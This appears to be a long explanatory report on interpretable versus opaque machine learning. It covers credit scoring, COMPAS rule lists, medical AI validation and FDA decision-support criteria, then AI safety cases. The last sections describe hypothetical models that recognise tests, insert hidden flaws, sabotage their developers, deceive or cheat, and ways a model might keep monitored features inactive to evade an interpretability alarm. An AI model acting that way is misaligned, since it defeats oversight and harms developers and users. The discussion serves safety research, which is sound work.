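The argument depends heavily on the first assumption. That assumption is reasonable for decision trees, since shallow trees can often approximate deeper ones, but for some neural networks, no short list of rules is a close approximation.

Chance helps explain why the set of good models is often large. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events, such as illness or job loss, that no application form records. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), when outcomes are noisy in this way, a very flexible model tends to fit accidents in its training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by using only simpler models, and a larger share of those perform close to the best.

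*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) relays a practical test: if several different algorithms perform similarly on the same data, a simple and accurate model may well exist. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues tried this on loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition in which entrants were meant to build black boxes and then explain them. An eight-layer neural network was right for 72.2% of borrowers, boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) for 72.3%, and logistic regression for 73.1%. A single decision tree with seven endpoints was right for about 72%.

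These models relied on different inputs, however. Scrambling one input, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the boosted trees' prediction loss by 18% but a readable additive model's by only 1%. Two equally accurate models could therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and the lender has some room to choose the model whose reasons look best.

### Three rules against COMPAS

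Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a short list of rules could match COMPAS. They used ProPublica's data on people in Broward County, Florida. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for the list with the lowest total of training error plus a penalty of 0.005 per rule, and proves that no list built from the same candidate rules does better. An extra rule is therefore worth adding only if it cuts errors by at least half a percentage point. One of the lists predicts an arrest within two years as follows:

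1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Across ten splits of the data, lists like this one predicted correctly for 66.5% of people on average, and COMPAS for 66.0%. The difference is much smaller than the variation between splits. The lists also did about as well as eight other methods, including random forests, which average many decision trees.

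This is good evidence against paying for a secret score that requires more than 130 answers. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin accepts that it would apparently be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison with random forests is more relevant. However, Angelino and colleagues ran the forests with default settings and gave them yes-or-no inputs instead of exact ages and offence counts, which may have made them less accurate.

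Matching COMPAS is also a modest achievement, since both it and the rule list are wrong about one person in three. Both wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black people than for white people. A likely reason is easy to see from the rule list, which uses age and prior offences. The Black people in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people. People can still dispute whether a court should use those factors, but both sides can see which ones the rule list uses.

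### What newer work adds

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, distinguishes noisy problems from ones where the input determines the answer, such as whether a photo contains a chair. Rudin says that complex neural networks dominate the second kind but have not made, and cannot make, "a dent" in many noisy problems.

That claim now looks too strong. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes a newer family of opaque neural networks as the state of the art on tabular data. Their advantage is uneven, though. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), one of these networks, TabPFNv2, scored within 0.02 of boosted trees on six of eight clinical datasets and clearly below them on the other two. Neither method is readable, so these results are only weak evidence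 of how a readable model would do.

Miftachov and colleagues also changed the last step of these networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes from past cases. Their version performed about as well as the originals across 55 datasets. A lender using it could show which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but an opaque network would still determine how similar each one was to the applicant.

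Whether readable rules lose accuracy can vary even within one task. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) found that readable rules for allocating donor kidneys lost essentially no accuracy for one group of organs but lost more for another. Checking for a readable alternative is also getting easier. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) offers a more efficient way to compute whole sets of good decision trees, which would make Rudin's milder reporting duty less of a burden.

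### Images, text and general-purpose models

Rudin accepts that vision, speech and language benefit from very complex models. Whether a simple model can do as well depends on how meaningful its inputs are, as well as on how much chance affects the outcome. Loan repayment is just as uncertain when a network is given every bank transaction, but a short formula is unlikely to work until someone turns the transactions into variables such as irregular income.

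For images, Rudin proposes building neural networks whose last steps people can follow. One such network, ProtoPNet, identifies birds by comparing parts of a photo with parts of training photos it has selected as typical of each species. It scores each similarity and adds up the weighted scores to choose a species. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation produced afterward. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

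But people can read only the end of that calculation, because a deep network still works out which parts look alike. They may also have to guess what a comparison is about. In her caption for one sparrow, Rudin writes that a prototype "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". ProtoPNet is more readable than an ordinary image network but much less readable than the three-rule list that matched COMPAS.

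The company Guide Labs has tried something similar with a general-purpose language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with a library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts. Like a concept bottleneck model, it passes information through named concepts before producing its output, but it also has a channel for information those concepts leave out. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

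This weakens the claim that interpretability is impractical for language models, although the evidence comes from the company that built the model. The model is still not readable throughout, because an ordinary neural network decides which concepts are present, and the extra channel carries whatever part of the model's behaviour the named concepts don't account for. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models relied more on the concepts and less on that unnamed part.

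## The view that tested performance should decide

Rudin's rule has little effect on tasks where no readable model performs as well as an opaque one, which may include reading medical scans. Some writers would accept opaque models for such tasks if careful tests show they work. Before adopting a model, a hospital should find out how often it is right, for which patients, and whether patients do better when doctors use it. On this view, a rule that also requires nameable features could harm patients by keeping a more accurate model out of use.

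### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues for this view from the history of medicine. People often expect experts to explain their advice in terms of causes. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will bear a certain load because they understand the relevant causes fairly completely, but doctors often lack that understanding. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use these drugs because patients got better on them.

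Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting an explanation that nobody had tested properly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers who gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer had to stop their trial early because more of those taking the supplements developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most presumably started with a plausible theory.

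London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses relies on associations learned from experience, which colleagues can't inspect. A less accurate model leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that they benefit patients in some other way. Hatherley rejects that charge and defends the value of interpretable systems in medicine.

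London also worries that readable models invite misuse. One model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. Doctors can read that association easily, but they can't tell from it what to do. Like Caruana, London thinks the prediction for asthmatics in the pneumonia case was sound under usual care but unsuited to deciding who should get that care. He proposes approving each model for a stated task, much as regulators approve a drug for stated conditions. Developers would first test the model on several datasets and in a trial against usual care, and would keep auditing it afterwards.

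The comparison with drugs is a good reason not to demand a mechanism before using something that works. It is a weaker reason to expect that a model tested successfully in one place will work elsewhere. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can depend on the scanner, how staff keep records and the treatments patients usually receive. The argument also doesn't support an opaque model that has only done well on old data, because the evidence London admires comes largely from trials on patients.

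### The charge that explanations give false assurance

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators should not require explanations of opaque medical models. They object to post-hoc explanations, which may make a doctor feel that she understands the model when she has only seen an approximation of it. They call this "ersatz understanding".

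Such explanations can also be unstable. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a quite different explanation, and even experts may be unable to justify the difference. If the model makes a mistake, investigators who rely on the explanation may look for the cause in the wrong place. Doctors may combine a simple explanation with what they already believe and become overconfident. Babic and colleagues add that a legal requirement would limit developers to models that a simpler model can approximate well. They expect this to reduce accuracy only slightly when the data are a few meaningful items from a medical record, but possibly a lot when they are images or genetic sequences.

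Much of this repeats Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations. But Rudin would replace the opaque model with a readable one, while Babic and colleagues would usually keep it and test it better.

The paper recommends that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, focus on how a system performs in the hands of its intended users. For at least some higher-risk devices, that would mean well-designed clinical trials. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and trust them because the FDA and other experts have examined the evidence. The paper also suggests letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, so it avoids the problem of approximation.

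Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. They would want a model that is interpretable by design, even if less accurate, if a hospital used predicted kidney damage to choose which patients get its few dialysis machines. Patients competing for treatment have a claim to know the rules in advance. By the same reasoning, Anna's loan seems closer to the dialysis case than to reading a scan, so someone could accept opaque diagnostic tools and still object to opaque credit scores.

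Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue similarly in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and protection against bias that people expect from them, and that thorough validation protects patients more directly. A 2026 review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still finds post-hoc explanations unstable, only partly faithful to the model and insufficiently validated in clinical use.

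*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can give doctors a working understanding of a model, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments with clinicians can test the claim about accuracy. If it is true, someone who cares only about results should want the explanations too, and the two sides would disagree less than they appear to.

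The case for testing also depends on what the model is allowed to do. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. When a doctor makes the final decision, she can at least compare the model's advice with other evidence about the patient.

### Whether people ask more of machines than of doctors

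Doctors may practise without being able to explain every diagnosis, so demanding full explanations from a machine can seem inconsistent. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge who explains a sentence lists the factors she considered and roughly how much each one counted. Nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain, and she may be wrong about what influenced her.

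Zerilli and colleagues accept that people should have a right to an explanation. They think the explanation for an algorithm's decision should be the kind a judge gives, such as which factors counted and in which direction, or what change would have led to a different result. In their view, more important decisions may call for more transparency, but the same standard should apply whether a person or a machine decides.

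Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a similar diagnosis by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. They think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. But this could equally be a reason to ask more of human decision-makers, as Vredenburgh does of bureaucracies.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that the inner workings of a machine sometimes matter. They cite the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system received a false reading from a sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. People could describe the system as they describe each other and say it "believed" the nose was too high. That description is accurate, but it leaves out the design's heavy reliance on one sensor, which was the fault engineers needed to find. Algorithms are also much easier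 to inspect and change than brains. They conclude that we should expect more transparency from algorithms by default, at least where the drawbacks are small.

They also doubt that every algorithm can give reasons of the kind a judge gives. An image classifier might depend on a quantity such as

*x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³,

where each *x* is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody has a word for this quantity. It may be true that the classifier would have seen a dog if one pixel had been blue, but that statement doesn't help anyone predict what it will do with the next picture. Zerilli and his co-authors take their examples from car insurance, where the factors are things like age and driving at night, so the algorithm's reasons are easy to put into words from the start.

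Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that humans may be as opaque as machines but argues that human opacity is less dangerous. Human brains evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so people have long experience of how human judgement goes wrong. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so they may make mistakes that no person would. They may also discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill would be just as reluctant to rely on a new kind of human whose hidden reasoning varied as much as that of AI systems.

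A large trial partly answers this objection because it can measure how often a particular model fails, even if its failures are strange. But the results may no longer apply if developers retrain the model. The comparison with people works best against a demand that every calculation be readable, since no doctor could meet that demand. It is a poor argument for dropping the naming requirement altogether, because we do expect doctors and judges to name the main factors behind their decisions.

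### The four criteria in US device law

American law combines evidence of performance with a requirement that doctors can understand what a tool relies on. In 2016 Congress removed some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

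1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

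Software that fails a criterion remains a device. Its developer can still sell it but has to follow the rules for devices, which may include getting FDA clearance or approval first. The law gives developers a reason to make their software reviewable but doesn't require it.

The fourth criterion comes closest to a requirement for nameable features. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) say the agency recommends that developers identify the medical information the software uses and describe in plain language its general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies. The output should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. These recommendations apply however complex the software is. The basis a doctor reviews therefore includes test results, so the two views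 overlap even within this criterion.

The full text, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), adds that recommendations should rest on "information whose meaning could be expected to be independently understood" by the intended user. In one of its examples, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The tool fails the fourth criterion because the developer does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, or which variables most influenced its advice. Doctors also can't tell whether the developer tested it on separate data, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.

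Naming the inputs is not always enough. Another tool in the Innolitics transcript ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies, and it clearly identifies the patient information it uses. It still fails, because doctors cannot see the full studies or tell which ones most closely matched the patient. In this case the FDA wants the evidence behind the recommendation. It doesn't ask for an account of any internal feature in either example.

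### Why scans and emergencies fall outside the exemption

Under the first criterion, the FDA treats software that measures an image or identifies a structure in it as a device, however well the developer names what the software finds. A concept bottleneck model that examined a knee X-ray, correctly reported a narrowed joint space and based its advice on that alone would still be a device. If a radiologist wrote "narrowed joint space" in a report and other software used those words, the input would normally count as medical information, and that software could fall outside device regulation if it met the remaining criteria.

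The same distinction applies to measurements. According to the Innolitics transcript, a single blood glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. In effect, the exemption favours information that a professional or an established test has already put into a familiar form. Software that has to extract the meaning itself gets more scrutiny, however well it describes its findings.

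Urgent decisions also fall outside the exemption because, as Faruq and Deoras explain, automation bias increases when a doctor has too little time to consider other information. A sepsis alarm therefore fails the fourth criterion even if every input has a familiar name. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is a device too, so the exemption does not ensure that patients can understand a recommendation.

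### One heart-risk tool in three versions

The guidance contains a useful comparison. A tool predicts a patient's risk of future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for brain natriuretic peptide (BNP). Faruq and Deoras set it beside two altered versions:

| Version | Criteria the officials cite as failed | Treatment by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
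| Original tool | 3 | does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Also uses genomic variants with no established relevance | 1 and 2 | regulates it as a device |
| Predicts risk over the next 24 hours | 4 | regulates it as a device |

The original tool fails the third criterion because it gives one specific output instead of a set of options. The agency chooses not to enforce the rules when only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is weaker than an exemption because the tool is still legally a device and the agency could change its policy. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the agency did not go so far as to say that such risk scores can meet the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revision keeps many existing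 policies and does not amount to broad deregulation.

The genomic version fails to qualify for the exemption partly because the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns, and partly because nobody has established that these variants matter for the recommendation. Naming the variants isn't the obstacle, since geneticists can identify a variant precisely and a doctor could read its label on a screen. The Innolitics transcript includes another tool that can qualify, in which a doctor enters a lung cancer patient's result from an authorised test for mutations in one gene, EGFR, and receives a list of suitable approved treatments. Its input is also genetic, but it comes from an authorised test and doctors know what the result means for treatment.

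The medical exemption is stricter than American credit law about relevance. A lender may give "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant can't see why it matters, but a developer who wants the exemption must use information whose relevance is supported by accepted sources. Both laws are mainly about inputs. The heart-risk example doesn't specify whether the original tool adds up points or runs a small neural network. A network could presumably qualify if its developer could tell doctors enough about its data, its validation and the variables that mattered most.

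The 24-hour version shows that being able to name the features can be irrelevant to whether the FDA regulates a tool. It uses the same four kinds of information as the original, and a doctor with an hour to spare could review them equally well. The FDA regulates it because doctors are unlikely to have that hour in an emergency.

Device regulation does not guarantee the kind of testing that London or Babic and colleagues want. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that many of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved used opaque models such as deep learning. Most had come through the 510(k) route, which requires a developer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, but does not usually require a clinical trial. An opaque imaging tool could thus reach hospitals without a trial showing that it helps patients, so American practice at that time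 fell short of the testing this view calls for.

### How far a trial's result reaches

Even a good trial is evidence only for the uses, patients and conditions it covered. London accepts this, and points out that the patients doctors see often differ from those in trials. The problem is greatest for rare kinds of patient. Suppose a trial of 1,000 people includes 20 with a particular lung disease. A model that is wrong about one in seven such patients still has a chance of (6/7)²⁰, or about 5%, of getting all 20 right. Its overall accuracy in the trial could be excellent, with little sign of this weakness.

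Larger trials reduce this uncertainty for the groups they include, but they can't cover later changes, such as a hospital buying a new scanner or no longer sending certain patients to intensive care. Names could help here, even for someone who cares only about outcomes. Doctors who know that a model treats asthma as a sign of low risk have a reason to retest it as soon as the care of asthmatics changes. Knowing the name doesn't replace the trial, since the theory behind radical mastectomy was also easy to state, but it helps the hospital see which changes to worry about. If nobody can name what the model relies on, the hospital has to depend on the audits London recommends, and an audit of outcomes would reveal the problem only after the model had misjudged some patients.

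## The view that named internal features should support a safety case

Even a good trial is less reassuring if the model can detect that it is being tested. A coding model might produce sound work when it detects a test but insert a hidden flaw in a company's real systems. Some safety researchers therefore also want evidence from inside the model. If engineers could name the internal features involved in deception and show that those features stay inactive while the model works, they would have a reason to trust it beyond its good behaviour in tests. The names would be for engineers and regulators, so someone like Anna wouldn't need to understand them.

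### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim about a system, evidence for the claim, and an argument for why the evidence supports it. A carmaker might claim that its automatic brakes will stop for a pedestrian at city speeds. The evidence could be a thousand runs on a test track, and the argument would have to explain why the track is enough like a wet street at night.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Carmakers, healthcare organisations and others adopted them later. Engineers often draw them as diagrams, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.

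Safety cases appeal to AI developers partly because they are flexible. A regulator can set the goal and let each company show how it meets that goal, which helps when companies take different approaches to safety and nobody has agreed on the right tests. In much of the early work, the argument was that a model was incapable of something dangerous, such as a new kind of cyberattack. Once a model has the capability, the developer has to argue instead that it won't use it, or that someone would stop the model in time.

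### Anthropic's interpretability sketch

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Grosse (2024) outlined possible versions of such an argument for the AI company Anthropic. ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) is Anthropic's category for models that could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping to make biological weapons or by doing AI research on their own. The sketches are hypothetical and are not company policy. They address the risk that a model secretly sabotages the company's work or the safety checks on the model itself.

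One safety case sketch relies on interpretability. Its central claim is that the model could not carry out sabotage without setting off an alarm based on its internal features. Staff would then examine the session in detail.

Engineers would start by looking for the relevant features. They would train a sparse autoencoder, or a similar tool, on the model's internal activity and work out what the resulting features represent. They would also check which features become active when they instruct the model to misbehave or alter its internal activity to make it misbehave.

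The sketch divides worrying features into two groups. Features of high concern, such as "intent to carry out a harmful plan", should almost never be active in ordinary work. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts. For example, deception needs no investigation when a model is playing a dishonest car salesman in a story, because the model has to represent deception to play the part.

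The engineers would then check whether the features affect the model's behaviour. They could take models that researchers have trained to misbehave, known as model organisms, and switch off one feature at a time. If the misbehaviour stops, it probably depended on that feature. They could also change the features that track whether the model is being tested, to find out whether it behaves worse when it doesn't recognise a test. To check the whole method, a red team would train a model to misbehave in one specific situation and try to get it past the same checks.

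The alarm would run continuously once the model is in use. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* quotes the rule that Anthropic would "discontinue the model and roll back to a weaker model" if features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, inside or outside the company.

### What an inactive feature would show

If the features of high concern stayed inactive for months, the company would conclude that the model had not attempted sabotage. That conclusion needs all of the following to be true:

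- The model cannot carry out serious sabotage without representing a harmful plan internally.
- The features the engineers found are active whenever such a plan is present, whatever form it takes.
- These features work in real use as they did in the tests.
- The model cannot keep them inactive while it plans.

It is hard to show that the engineers have found every feature they need. Switching off a feature in a model organism shows at most that this model depended on it. Another model might reach the same result through a different combination of features, or through something a sparse autoencoder doesn't pick out as a feature.

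Goldowsky-Dill argues that features of high concern would be hard to find. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs, and features of high concern should rarely be active. Engineers would therefore have to use unusual data, such as the model's activity on transcripts of harmful behaviour, or study a version of the model from before its safety training. Either way, they would be hoping that the features carry over to the finished model in normal use. Goldowsky-Dill thinks they could gather enough evidence to believe this is likely, but would struggle to be highly confident.

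Features of medium concern are easier to find, because engineers can look for them in harmless settings. They might find a deception feature while the model plays Mafia, a game in which players lie about who they are. They could then test whether the feature also activates when the model says that code with a hidden back door is safe.

A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem. It suggested that the alarm could depend on a combination of features, such as when a feature for harmful intent is active but the features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. People could name that combination ("harmful intent outside fiction"), but they would have to test this name separately from the names of the individual features.

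Grosse thinks it implausible that a model could work out how to manipulate its own internal activity without a training signal, but notes that a real safety case would have to justify this claim. The sketch therefore rules out training the model against the features that the alarm uses, since that could teach the model to plan in ways the alarm misses. A commenter on the post proposed an experiment in which researchers ask a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and see whether larger models are better at it.

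The red team's exercises would give only a rough estimate of how often the alarm fails. As with the 20 lung patients in the earlier trial example, a perfect score on a few model organisms could hide a serious failure rate. The score is also informative only if a model deliberately trained to misbehave resembles one that came to misbehave by accident, which it may not. Grosse judges that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

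### How much to expect from looking inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic about where the research is heading. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025), he compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but it isn't reliable. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. Developers could then retrain the model and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working.

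Amodei said he would bet strongly on reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But he expected extremely capable AI as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he worried that the scan would come too late.

Amodei's evidence includes an exercise in which a red team introduced a fault into a model and several other teams found it. Some of those teams made good use of interpretability tools, although they may not have needed them. Anthropic had also found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet, and a safety case depends on finding the dangerous ones in particular.

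Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think this research is unlikely to work. An advanced model takes terabytes to store, but a person needs an explanation perhaps a paragraph long. An explanation that short has to leave out rare cases, and the danger is often in those cases. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking each molecule.

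They also point to the poor record of interpretability methods. One popular method highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model, but the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced some of the trained model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different dataset. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team said it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

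The point about compression is a strong objection to explaining a whole model, but a weaker one to Anthropic's sketch, which only requires engineers to recognise certain features. The Google DeepMind result is more worrying for the sketch, because detecting harmful intent is close to what the alarm would have to do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers choose a property such as honesty, find the pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it, and strengthen or weaken that pattern. Researchers using this method start with a name and look for a matching signal, rather than trying to name the signals a sparse autoencoder finds. Someone could therefore accept most of this criticism and still put a named internal feature in a safety case.

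Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) why he no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that behavioural tests have serious flaws, since models can already detect evaluations. But he thinks people who dismiss those tests as unreliable should hold interpretability to the same standard. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that, without a major breakthrough, either approach will provide this for systems far more intelligent than people.

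Nanda's main worry for a safety case is how to prove that something, such as deception, is absent. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule it out. In the discussion of the post, someone suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. Nanda replied that even that part might contain many small rules that make sense one by one but have unexpected effects together. He also doubted that anyone could understand that much of a model.

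Nanda nevertheless wants interpretability as one of several defences, because it may catch things that other methods miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss one sabotaging model in five and an internal alarm misses half. If the failures are independent, only one model in ten gets past both. If every model that gets past the tests also gets past the alarm, the combination still misses one in five, the same as the tests alone. A safety case that uses both therefore needs evidence about how often they miss the same models, as well as how accurate each one is.

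Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says his team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods it can check on concrete tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect something they have chosen in advance. Choosing the target in advance makes a probe easier to test but narrower. The pneumonia researchers discovered the asthma pattern without looking for it, and a probe for a known danger would not have shown it to them.

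### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues work in the field from which AI developers borrowed safety cases. They argue that the developers have left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain the case until they retire the system. They list the hazards, eliminate those they can, reduce the others, and record who has accepted the risk that remains. AI developers have mostly argued, after training a model, that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong with it.

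An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its design that reduced the chance of a crash, not only because the test planes didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety argument written at the end of the design process can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision someone has already made.

This criticism applies only partly to the interpretability sketch, because the alarm keeps running after release and the ban on training against the monitored features is a decision about development. But the sketch concentrates on catching a model that might already be inclined towards sabotage. It offers much less on which training methods would make that inclination less likely.

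Feakins and colleagues give their own example of a safety case, in which the main claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Deception is one of two hazards under that claim, and the developer has to show how it controls that hazard during development, at release and afterwards. Feakins and colleagues accept qualitative evidence about a model's internals, so named features could be part of such a case.

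They also criticise an existing AI safety case for putting evidence directly beneath a claim without an argument to connect them. A report that a "deception" feature stayed inactive would have this fault if the developer did not explain why inactivity means the model wasn't deceiving anyone. Published standards help car engineers decide how much evidence is enough. Developers of the most capable AI models have no equivalent, so nobody has settled how accurate a feature's label must be or how many model organisms an alarm must detect.

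### Internal features in assessments before release

So far, developers have used internal features for more limited purposes than those in the sketch. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic investigated whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers can weaken the internal signal associated with this recognition and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the original result made it look safer than it was. Nanda cites this work as an example of simple steering doing better than more complex methods. In steering, researchers add or subtract a pattern of activity inside the model.

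A feature's name can be less accurate for this use than for an alarm. The engineers can see whether the model's behaviour changes, and a change is informative even if "recognises a test" isn't quite the right description. If nothing changes, though, they still need to know whether they weakened the right signal.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a more recent example in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studies the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It cites an Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests, which reports that features labelled "strategic manipulation" were active while a model cheated. This is encouraging, but the correlation doesn't show that the features caused the cheating. Anthropic also knew about the cheating from the model's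 behaviour, whereas an alarm for sabotage would have to work when no one had noticed anything.

Anthropic has also tested its wider audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditors identified all three without wrongly accusing the other two. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The sample was also small, and a method that catches only half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight. Because the test covered the audit as a whole, it doesn't show how much any named feature contributed.

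### What the low-risk conclusion rested on

In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report that came close to a full safety case for misalignment, meaning the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company knew of no earlier example from another leading developer. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report covered nine ways a model might cause a catastrophe.

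Researchers had expected a safety case to rest on what a model can do, whether its aims are acceptable, and whether people can control it. Interpretability evidence would mainly support the claim about its aims. Bowman found that this structure worked poorly for current models. Without monitoring, they could already "do a lot of quite scary things", so Anthropic could not just argue that they were harmless.

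Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument, with eight main claims about misalignment. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and general misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Evidence from internal features would mostly be part of the alignment assessment, so it is a small part of the whole argument. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

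Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, ai.rud.is, 2026).

METR then reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

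The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says that the company made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change during that process.

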